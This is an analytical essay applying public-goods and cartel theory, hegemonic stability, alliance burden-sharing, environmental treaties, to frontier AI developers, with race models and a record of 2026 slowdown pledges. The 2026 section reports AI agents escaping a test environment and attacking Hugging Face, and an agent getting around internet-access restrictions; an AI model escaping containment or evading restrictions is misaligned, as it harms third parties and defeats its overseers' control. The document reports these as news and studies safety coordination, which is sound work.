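The idea comes from the economist Charles Kindleberger's *The World in Depression* (1973). In 1931, a banking crisis in Vienna spread to Berlin, London and New York. Kindleberger argued that the depression became so deep because no country would keep its market open to goods that others were desperate to sell, lend abroad when private lending dried up, or supply cash during a panic. Britain had done these things before 1914. Kindleberger wrote that in 1929 "the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't" (reprinted in Eichengreen and DeLong, *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*).

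In Olson's terms, a stable world economy is a public good, and the hegemon is the member with a large enough stake to provide it alone. Kindleberger wrote that there had to be one stabiliser, but he did not think it would always have to be a single country. The future he found most attractive, though perhaps least likely, was for countries to cede some sovereignty to international institutions.

### Leaders who pay and leaders who compel

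*The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal 1985) distinguishes two versions of the theory. In one, a benevolent leader itself pays for the good, and everybody gains. In the other, a coercive leader makes other states contribute and may keep most of the benefit. The United States did both after 1945. It gave Western Europe aid under the Marshall Plan, and in August 1971 it put a 10 per cent surcharge on imports until other countries agreed to revalue their currencies.

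A very large state may not punish a small one. Eichengreen (1987), in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, modelled two countries with fixed exchange rates. The smaller one decides whether to devalue, which makes its exports cheaper, and the larger one then decides whether to retaliate. In the following example, a country that devalues gains 3 units of output from the other, unless the other devalues too. Each devaluation also reduces stability, causing a worldwide loss of 5 that the countries bear in proportion to their size.

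| | Two equal countries | Leader with 80% of output |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the country that devalues first, if the other tolerates it | 0.5 | 2 |
| Loss to the other country if it tolerates this | 5.5 | 7 |
| Loss to the other country if it retaliates | 5 | 8 |
| Result | Neither devalues | The smaller country devalues |

The equal countries deter each other from devaluing because each would retaliate. The leader does not want to devalue, since it would gain 3 and lose 4, but it also tolerates the smaller country's devaluation because retaliating would leave it worse off. Eichengreen compared the leader to a dominant firm that will not start a price war against a small rival. The leader decides only once in this model, but a leader that expected many small countries to follow the first might retaliate as a warning.

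### When a few states replace the leader

Snidal pointed out that the theory assumes both that the good is public and that the other states cannot act together. If a few of them can, the hegemon's decline may leave the world better off. His argument uses the k-group, the smallest number of members who would gain from providing a good even if all the others rode free.

Suppose that an emergency fund for countries in crisis costs 45 a year and is worth 100 to the world. Doubling the fund costs another 45 and adds benefits of 80. At first, one state receives half of the benefits. It pays for the small fund, which is worth 50 to it, but not to double it, because it would gain only 40 for another 45. Later, this state declines and two middle-sized states catch up with it, so that each of the three receives 22% of the benefits. None of them would then pay for even the small fund alone, and no two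 would pay for it together, because they would receive 44 for a cost of 45. The three together form a k-group and can gain by sharing the cost of the doubled fund.

| | Share of the benefit under the leader | Net gain | Share of the benefit after its decline | Net gain if three states share the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader | 50% | 5 | 22% | 9.6 |
| Each middle-sized state | 8% | 8 | 22% | 9.6 |
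| All other states together | 34% | 34 | 34% | 61.2 |
| World | | 55 | | 90 |

Everybody gains, including the former leader. None of the three has a reason to leave, because the other two would then stop paying. But if the three fail to agree, there is no fund, which is the outcome Kindleberger feared.

A fourth state of similar size would make agreement harder. If four states each received 16.5 per cent of the benefit, any three of them would still gain from paying for the small fund, so each of the four would prefer to leave and let the others pay.

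Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, thought Snidal had defended his conclusion badly, but reached the same conclusion with a different model. Even when a few states have enough to gain from cooperating, they may need a regular way of working together. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* argues that a small set of great powers, such as the G7, can jointly stabilise the world economy only if an institution shapes their behaviour.

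### Institutions that outlast their founder

Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) explains how cooperation might survive a leader's decline. He argued that a hegemon's most lasting contribution may be the institutions it sets up, because they make later agreements easier to reach and violations easier to see. Such institutions are easier to maintain than to create. The United States led the creation of the postwar trading rules, which kept developing after its share of the world economy had shrunk.

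In the repeated public-goods game, cooperation is easier to sustain when players detect free riders faster. With four players, the critical discount factor is 50 per cent if the others notice a free rider after one round, and 71 per cent if they need two.

*Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) combines repetition, institutions and unequal states in one model. The largest state decides how much effort to ask of the others, which then decide whether to take part. A larger leader asks for more, so fewer states join. In simulations with many small states, increasing the leader's size from a third to half of the others' combined size raised the effort it demanded by 59 per cent and reduced the share of the others taking part, measured by size, from 44 to 32 per cent.

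Participation therefore rises as a leader declines, although each participant does less. A larger leader is also more inclined to exclude non-contributors, because its threat to suspend all cooperation is less believable. A small state's contribution matters less to a larger leader, so the leader has less reason to halt the scheme when that state stops contributing. However, in the model, as in Keohane's account, larger leaders have more reason to build institutions.

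### What three or six episodes can prove

The main evidence for hegemonic stability consists of two periods of order, under Britain before 1914 and under the United States after 1945, and one period of disorder between them. Theorists built their explanation from these three episodes, so the episodes are not an independent test of it. Many other things also changed between these periods. The interwar years had war debts and reparations, and after 1945 the Western countries faced a common enemy.

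Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, divided the historical record into six periods and asked whether trade was more open when one state dominated. The theory explained three of the periods well but could not fully explain the others, including the years between the wars, when the United States was already the largest economy but did not open its market. Stone and colleagues add that when British power peaked, there were more bilateral deals rather than unconditional free trade. Their own model has trouble with the late 1940s, when a dominant United States chose rules open to many countries. They attribute this to US rivalry with the Soviet Union, which is plausible but explains only that case.

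Eichengreen's evidence on monetary history also weakens the theory. Even when one country dominated, the international monetary system depended on negotiation and collaboration among several. He found, too, that a leading country's efforts to stabilise the system tend to erode its ability to keep doing so. Under the Bretton Woods system, the United States promised to exchange dollars held by foreign governments for gold. Other countries needed dollars, but the more they held, the less believable the promise became. The United States abandoned it in 1971.

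A few historical episodes cannot securely confirm or refute a theory. Gowa's *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* argues that the critics overstated their case. The historical record is compatible with the claim that a dominant state can help, but it gives little support to the claim that order needs one.

### Who pays for NATO

Alliances provide better data because many members face the same threat and publish their defence spending every year. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, treated deterrence as a public good, since every ally benefits when NATO prevents an attack on one of them. A large country values deterrence more in absolute terms, so they expected it to spend a larger share of its income on defence. In 1964, the United States spent 9 per cent of its gross national product on defence, Britain 7 per cent, Belgium 3.7 per cent and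 Luxembourg 1.7 per cent.

Across fourteen NATO allies, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. This is statistically significant, but it depends heavily on which countries are included. Without the United States, the correlation falls to 0.36, which is not significant. Without Portugal, it rises to 0.73. Portugal was poor but spent 7.7 per cent on defence, partly to fight an independence movement in Angola. That goal was unrelated to NATO's purposes, although the extra forces may also have strengthened the alliance.

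A more convincing test used the pipelines and depots that NATO members funded jointly. Each member paid a fixed percentage of every project, so a small country could not leave the next one to others. Here the pattern reversed, and countries with larger national incomes contributed a smaller share of their income. The same countries behaved differently under a different cost-sharing rule, so national character is unlikely to explain who paid. But the depots were in continental Europe and became the property of the host countries, which gave some small members another reason to pay.

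The link between an ally's size and its military spending was hard to find after 1967, when NATO began planning to meet an attack with conventional forces before using nuclear weapons. Tanks on one ally's border protect that ally more than the others, so each had a stronger reason to pay for its own. Researchers found the link again in data from after 2002. Oneal and Whatley (1996), in *The effect of alliance membership on national defense burdens, 1953--88*, pointed out that few studies had checked whether larger countries outside alliances also spend a larger share of their income on defence. If they do, the correlation within NATO is not evidence of free riding.

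After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NATO members agreed to move towards spending 2 per cent of GDP on defence within ten years. Only the United States, Britain and Greece met that level then. By NATO's estimates for 2025, every member with armed forces met it. The United States' share had fallen from about 3.7 to 3.2 per cent, while Poland was spending about 4.5 per cent, Lithuania 4 and Latvia 3.7. Closeness to Russia had become a better predictor than size of the share of GDP a member spent.

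At their summit in The Hague in June 2025, the NATO allies promised to spend 5 per cent of GDP on defence and security by 2035. At least 3.5 per cent is to go to core military spending and up to 1.5 per cent to related needs such as infrastructure and cyber security. Germany planned to reach 3.5 per cent on core defence by 2029, but Spain's government said it could do its part with 2.1 per cent. The allies will review their progress in 2029.

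Olson and Zeckhauser's model allows for part of this change, because a country that feels more threatened values defence more. They also thought that a large ally could not credibly threaten to abandon the others once it had signed a treaty. Donald Trump made such threats, and European governments took them seriously enough to plan for a smaller American role. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 also pushed these governments to spend more, so we cannot tell from the rise in spending how much Trump's threats achieved.

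### Treaties that have to enforce themselves

There is no world government to make states keep environmental treaties. Barrett therefore asked, in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), which agreements states would keep out of self-interest, and found that these can do little when many countries share the resource. He extended the argument in *A Theory of International Co-operation* (1998).

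A simple version uses the k-group. Suppose each of 100 countries can cut its emissions at a cost of 10, and each cut brings the same benefit to every country. Countries first decide whether to sign an agreement, and the signatories then cut only if they gain as a group.

| Benefit of one cut to each country | Countries in a stable treaty | World's gain from the treaty | World's gain if all 100 cut |
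|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1,170 | 39,000 |
| 1 | 11 | 990 | 9,000 |
| 0.11 | 91 | 91 | 100 |

In the second row, eleven signatories each pay 10 and get 11 back. If one left, the other ten would only break even, so they would stop cutting and the one that left would lose its gain of 1. A twelfth signatory would save 10 by leaving and lose only 1, because the other eleven would continue. The treaty covers nearly every country only when each cut is barely worth making. Barrett concluded that for some problems three countries are "too many", while for others even 200 are a "small" number.

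A long-lasting relationship can support more cooperation than this one-off choice. In one example from FAO, up to 67 countries can sustain full cooperation by threatening to punish those who cheat, provided that they care almost as much about the future as the present. Real treaties still often attract more members by requiring less of them. According to FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, the International Plant Protection Convention, with 81 signatories, was weaker than regional agreements on plant pests, one of which had a committee that decided by majority vote. The Paris Agreement of 2015 attracted nearly every country by letting each choose its own climate target.

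Inequality can reduce the number of countries that need to cooperate, because a few may cause most of the damage. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* suggests that climate talks among the twenty or so largest emitters would achieve more than talks among all UN members. Splitting the UN into smaller blocs that include minor emitters would not help.

### The Montreal Protocol and climate clubs

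The main exception to Barrett's pattern is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It is both large and deep. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and they have phased out about 99 per cent of the substances it controls.

Part of the explanation is that the United States, the largest producer, had reason to act alone. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency put the treaty's benefits to the United States at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer, and the costs at $21 billion. Even if no other country had acted, American cuts would have brought benefits of about $1.4 trillion. As in Olson's privileged groups, one member was willing to pay.

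That does not explain why poor countries joined. The protocol banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 its richer members agreed to pay the poorer members' extra costs. It came into force only after at least eleven countries that together used two thirds of these chemicals had ratified it, so no country had to commit alone. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes. Because these factors operated together, it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

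Climate change lacks most of them. Cutting emissions costs much more, and no country gains enough to solve the problem alone. In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed borrowing the trade penalty for a "climate club", whose members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations, clubs without penalties achieved hardly anything, while modest tariffs attracted wide membership as long as the required carbon price was not too high.

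In the second row of the table above, a country saves 9 by staying out of a treaty that continues without it. If each member's tariff costs an outsider 0.2, an outsider loses 4 when there are 20 members and stays out. With 46 members, it loses 9.2 and does better to join. Large importers' tariffs hurt outsiders more, so a few great powers may be enough to start a club that draws in the rest, even where a hundred small countries would not be.

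The penalty works only if members are willing to impose it. Tariffs raise prices for a member's own consumers and invite retaliation, especially from a large outsider. The closest existing measure is the European Union's charge on the carbon emitted in making imported goods such as steel and cement, which took full effect in January 2026. It differs from Nordhaus's club because it covers only some products and depends on each product's emissions, not on whether the exporting country has joined an agreement. That same month, the United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time, so a club would now have to penalise the world's largest importer or do without its participation.

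## Frontier AI developers as a group: how many, how unequal, and models of their race

A climate club with 100 possible members may need dozens to join before its tariffs draw in the rest. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, are a much smaller group. They compete for customers and investors, but one serious accident could harm all of them and everyone else. Researchers have modelled this competition as a race since at least 2013. Most find that more competitors make the race more dangerous, but they disagree about whether a large lead by one developer makes it safer.

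### What the developers share

All developers benefit when the others show restraint in training and releasing more capable models. Whether this restraint is a sum or a weakest-link good depends on who could cause a disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that every developer's research adds to the danger, so each one that slows down helps a little. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that the danger depends only on the most advanced firm's technology. Restraint is then close to a weakest-link good, because a single firm that pushes ahead exposes everybody. The match is not exact, because a careless follower does no harm until it overtakes the leader, whereas a dyke can fail at any neglected stretch.

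Security against theft is closer to a pure weakest-link good. If several companies hold equally capable models, a thief needs to get past only one of them, so security, like the dyke, is harder to maintain when there are more companies. Misuse is similar, because if one company's model refuses to help someone, they can try another's. Safety methods are a best-shot good if their inventors publish them, because one good method can serve every developer.

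Public trust looks most like a common-pool resource. A careless release uses up some of the goodwill that other companies also rely on, and may bring stricter laws for all of them. But a careful company can win customers from a disgraced rival, so trust is only partly shared.

The comparison with a commons leaves out the prize for coming first. Herders gain from the grass their animals eat, whether or not they reach the pasture before their neighbours. Gan tried to measure how much the prize matters in a scenario with three developers. If they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on research would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4 per cent.

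At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. If the developers were merely impatient and ignored the danger they impose on one another, they would refuse the delay only if it lowered the hazard by less than 0.0075, so the rest of their unwillingness to wait must come from the prize. This result depends on the scenario, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the developers would race at that speed.

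The developers may not face a free-rider problem. In *Racing to Ruin*, when the risk is high compared with the profit from going further, each firm prefers to stop if its rival stops too. The firms then need to trust each other to stop, as in the experiments with weakest-link games. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that racing is worthwhile whatever a rival does, partly because racing makes the rival more likely to race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest alone could lead states to favour a moratorium.

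### How many there are, and how unequal

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines its results into an Intelligence Index. The table gives index scores from September 2026. Anybody can download and run the models marked "open-weight". Their scores come from a comparison that Xiaomi cited when it released its own open-weight model.

| Developer and model | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
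| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 53 |
| Xiaomi, MiMo-V2.6-Pro (open-weight) | 46 |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 45 |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 44 |

Google, Meta and xAI also train models at or near this level. The best score on the research institute Epoch AI's own Capabilities Index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the trend since September 2024 is about 14 points a year. In May 2026 it estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best ones, a gap of roughly 5 points at that pace. If the lag stays at four months, a developer that keeps a dangerous ability to itself delays the spread of that ability by only about four months, unless the open-weight developers hold back too.

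The two leaders have nearly equal revenue. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, and Axios reported in late September that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. The figures give the pair an effective number of 2.0, though they are two months apart.

Computing power is harder to assign to companies because some developers rent it. Amazon planned to invest about $220 billion in 2026 and Alphabet, Google's parent company, about $200 billion, much of it in data centres. Anthropic rents computing power from both. In September 2026, Epoch ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts, but xAI led neither index.

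Countries are more unequal than the two leading companies. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in their sample in March 2025 and China about 15 per cent. That gives an effective number of about 1.7 countries, however the others divide the remaining tenth. The sample covered only part of the world's capacity and is now more than a year old.

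The number of frontier AI developers depends on whether followers count. The AI Futures Project's example has three frontier companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at almost any intellectual task. If three leaders each held 30 per cent of the computing power and 69 followers shared the other 10 per cent, the effective number of developers would be 3.7, not much more than the 3 there would be without the followers. This is a sensible measure if danger grows with the total amount of research. If any developer above some level of ability could cause a disaster, the relevant number is how many have reached that level, however small their shares.

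### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents a simple model, since extended by other researchers, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

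A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill matters more when the maximum capability μ is higher. When μ is 10, a team gains little by skimping on safety, because doing so adds at most 1 to its score.

Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also becomes less safe in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs x/n. The gain and the cost balance when

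s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety, if this is more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win anyway and so has less to lose by being careless. The table applies the paper's formulas to this case and two others, with e at 1.

| Maximum capability μ | Teams | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
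| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Risk falls as skill matters more. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak among five teams than among two.

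This race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities, because teams that are nearly level both cut corners on safety. Seeing what rivals do helps firms in a cartel cooperate, but the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model race only once, so they cannot respond to what a rival does. Information is less harmful when enmity is lower. With two teams and μ at 1, halving the enmity cuts the risk from 67 to 42 per cent if everybody's capability is known, and from 67 to 56 per cent if each team knows only its own.

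### More developers, and whether they can see one another

Gan's model also gives a reason to expect more danger from more developers. If three developers share the danger equally, each takes account of only a third of the hazard it adds, and with six the share falls to a sixth. So if the industry's total hazard at a given research effort does not depend on the number of developers, each races harder as others join. If each newcomer instead brings its own fixed hazard, the developers may slow down, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations. Restraint by one developer achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown.

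The number of developers matters less if they can see one another stop. *Racing to Ruin* models a race in which a firm that stops cannot restart. Once the danger is so great that the last active firm would want to stop, any firm that stops knows that its rival will see this and stop too. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to any number of firms, since each stop leaves one fewer in the race. The argument requires every firm to notice a stop immediately, just as the threat to stop contributing in the repeated public-goods game relied on immediate notice. If firms learn of a stop slowly enough, there are equilibria in which nobody ever stops. Even if they learn of it fairly quickly, each firm would prefer to stop second.

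### Whether a clear lead lowers the risk

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when everybody can see the winner's lead, the winner is more careful the larger that lead is. Its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a team that leads the next by 0.3 causes a disaster 70 per cent of the time, and a team that leads by 1 or more takes every precaution.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a two-state race whose winner depends partly on luck. In the model, a race is decisive if a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety does more to improve a state's chance of winning. When states know each other's capabilities, those with very different capabilities compete less and those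 with similar capabilities compete more. In the simulations, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge in less decisive races, but more dangerous once a performance advantage of 0.1 gave a state more than about a 65 per cent chance of winning.

A lead may not ease a race if rivals misjudge it. In 1957, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built them in a hurry. By 1961, as Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, it had 40 and discovered that the Soviet Union had only 4. Rivals could also misjudge an AI company's lead, because the company may use models internally before anyone outside knows about them. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when rivals take longer to observe a new capability, because a firm can build a larger lead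 before they respond.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) give a stronger reason to worry about a lead. In their model, a laggard can cause a disaster without finishing first, by deploying what it has before it understands the technology well. Suppose the laggard's payoff is 0 if it wins, −0.5 if it loses and −1 if there is a disaster, and it expects to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 29 per cent chance of winning, an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 60 per cent chance of losing anyway. Its expected payoff from deploying is −0.11 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.41, which is better than −0.5, so it deploys.

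If losing reduced the laggard's payoff by only 0.2, deploying would reduce it by 0.23, and the laggard would wait. It would also wait if its technology had little chance of working. So Stafford and colleagues find that a gap is safer than a tie when enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, and more dangerous when enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable. In the dangerous case, the risk falls if the laggard catches up, because it can then achieve the same performance with a technology it understands better. With three competitors, two leaders and one laggard can be the safest arrangement at intermediate levels of enmity and capability.

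*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports part of this argument. It reports that players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and that players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. But they were people playing a simplified game, not companies with reputations and regulators.

In all these models, a very large lead that everyone knows about lowers the risk. Their results for smaller leads differ mainly because they make different assumptions about whose mistakes count. Emery-Xu and colleagues also examined a version in which safety is a weighted sum of the winner's and the loser's precautions. If the two are weighted equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its capability, each takes 45 per cent less care than when only the winner's precautions count, unless both were already fully careful. Each state takes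 less care because its rival shares the benefit, as with any public good.

A leader may also use its lead to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can pause and resume development, and the danger depends on how far the most advanced firm is above a safety level that rises slowly. In the equilibrium with restraint, the firm that is behind always races to catch up, and the leader pauses at some distance above the safety level until either that level or its rival catches up.

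Suppose two evenly matched firms could each increase their profits by 10 per cent a year by racing, and that safety improves half as fast as they can develop AI. If both slowed down to match safety, their profits would grow by 5 per cent a year without danger. Both are therefore better off slowing down if racing carries a yearly risk of disaster above 5 per cent. Even then, racing can also be an equilibrium, unless the risk is high enough to rule it out.

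*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that firms race no matter how large the disaster would be. The disaster harms a firm equally whoever causes it, so its size doesn't affect the choice between going first and going second. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, by contrast, a firm's own restraint can lead its rival to stop.

*To regulate or not* (Han and co-authors, 2019) shows that developers can be tempted to race even when carelessness endangers only the careless developer. Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100, which they split if they tie. A careless developer beats a careful one but has a 40 per cent chance of failing and leaving the prize to its rival. Against a careful rival, carelessness earns 60 on average and care earns 50. Against a careless rival, carelessness earns 42 and care earns 40. Both developers are therefore careless,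 although both would earn more if both were careful. If the chance of failure were 60 per cent, neither of two careful developers would gain by becoming careless.

A follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), models a race in which some developers have many more connections, and so more influence, than others. This inequality reduced the conflict between private and common interests, which suggests that regulators could concentrate on a few influential developers. However, a company can be influential without leading in technology, and vice versa.

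A lead also gives the leader something to offer. In another draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When technological leadership is very valuable, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is nearly level presumably has too good a chance of winning to accept, while a leader far ahead has little reason to share its discoveries.

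## What the evidence predicts for frontier AI, and the record of 2025 and 2026

Race models rest on assumed payoffs, while the evidence on farmers, firms and states comes from groups whose members had to hold back, pay or punish one another. That evidence supports several conditional predictions about frontier AI developers. Events in 2026 allow a first check, but there is only one group of developers, and it has openly discussed joint restraint for less than a year.

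### Pledges, pauses and accords

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Version 3.0 dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

In July, OpenAI lost control of about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, while testing their hacking skills. The agents escaped from their closed environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*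 (2026).

Later that month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow everyone down. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026).

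Axios reported that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. The Press Trust of India reported that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access.

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, posted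 "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

After a summit later that month, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

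On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked Congress for binding rules and announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people.

| Prediction | Condition | Record up to early December 2026 |
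|---|---|---|
| A leader with a large stake pays for some safety alone | Its own gain exceeds the cost | Anthropic delayed its next model, but waits much less time between models than it wants the law to require |
| The smallest or trailing firm is the first to defect | It can take customers before rivals respond | Google released new models while Anthropic held its own back, but no agreement forbade this |
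| Uniform rules divide unequal members | Nobody compensates those who lose | Developers disagree about what to measure and who should enforce it |
| Agreements that attract everybody ask for little | No outside authority enforces them | The White House accord covers controls and audits, but not speed |
| The strong restrain themselves where they need the weak | The weak can withhold something | Employees asked for the means to slow down, and company heads later endorsed slowing down |
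| A few great powers can suffice | Each trusts what the other is doing | The United States and China agreed to talk, but not to any limits |

### Restraint that a leader pays for alone

In Olson's theory, a member with a large stake provides some of the shared good, but less than would be best for the group. Anthropic's behaviour in November fits both parts. Its model had led the Artificial Analysis index in September, and the company accepted the delay without waiting for its rivals. The delay was six weeks, about a third of the four months by which Epoch estimated that open-weight models trailed the best ones.

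But Anthropic now waits only 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on its successors, with an exception for safety work, while Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026) noted the difference in his newsletter, citing Reuters. One would expect a shorter wait from a company that bears the whole burden of waiting but shares the benefit. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic regards its measures as experiments, so it may simply be starting with a short wait to see how it works.

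It is hard to judge how much the delay hurt Anthropic. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic continued smaller research projects, which will make up for some of the lost time. Its shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose by 16 per cent on the day of the announcement. But UA.News' Chinese edition notes that a broker recommended the shares for the first time that day and that they joined a major stock index, so the rise doesn't show that investors thought the delay was harmless.

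Some of the benefits also go to Anthropic alone. Better security protects its models from theft, and Amodei writes that many recruits join because of a particular safety practice. He asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, which then usually take more interest in the practice. In Olson's terms, these recruits are a selective incentive, since only companies that behave responsibly attract them.

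Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages others to copy its safety practices but also to race towards more powerful AI. He adds that even the best safety practices are badly inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks Anthropic's record justifies its strategy.

OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence for Olson's prediction, because OpenAI had to regain control of its own agents whatever its rivals did. Still, OpenAI said the September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Both companies therefore slowed somewhat on their own, despite the pressure described in the July letter.

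### Rivals and outsiders

In a price cartel, the smallest member has the most to gain by cheating, but the closest case in 2026 involves Google, a large company. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and said the last ranked first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic was holding back new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Google broke no agreement, and had probably trained these models before anyone could have negotiated one. But when the leader waits, a company that is behind has an opportunity to catch up.

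Anthropic has said it would act as a conditional cooperator. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quotes it as expecting to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Players in the public-goods experiments were told after every round what the others had done, but AI developers get no such report. OpenAI said in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards.

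The developers of the leading open-weight models are further from any agreement. Xiaomi, Z.ai and Moonshot AI are Chinese, while all six companies that signed the White House accord are American. The cartel evidence predicts that companies outside an agreement will benefit from the signatories' restraint and expand at their expense, as oil producers outside OPEC did in the early 1980s.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a reason to expect less of this in AI. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American developers. They learn, for example, by training on the output of American models and copying methods that American companies have shown to work. Other oil producers can still pump as much as before when Saudi Arabia cuts its output, but followers in AI lose some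 of the ideas they build on when the leader stops releasing models.

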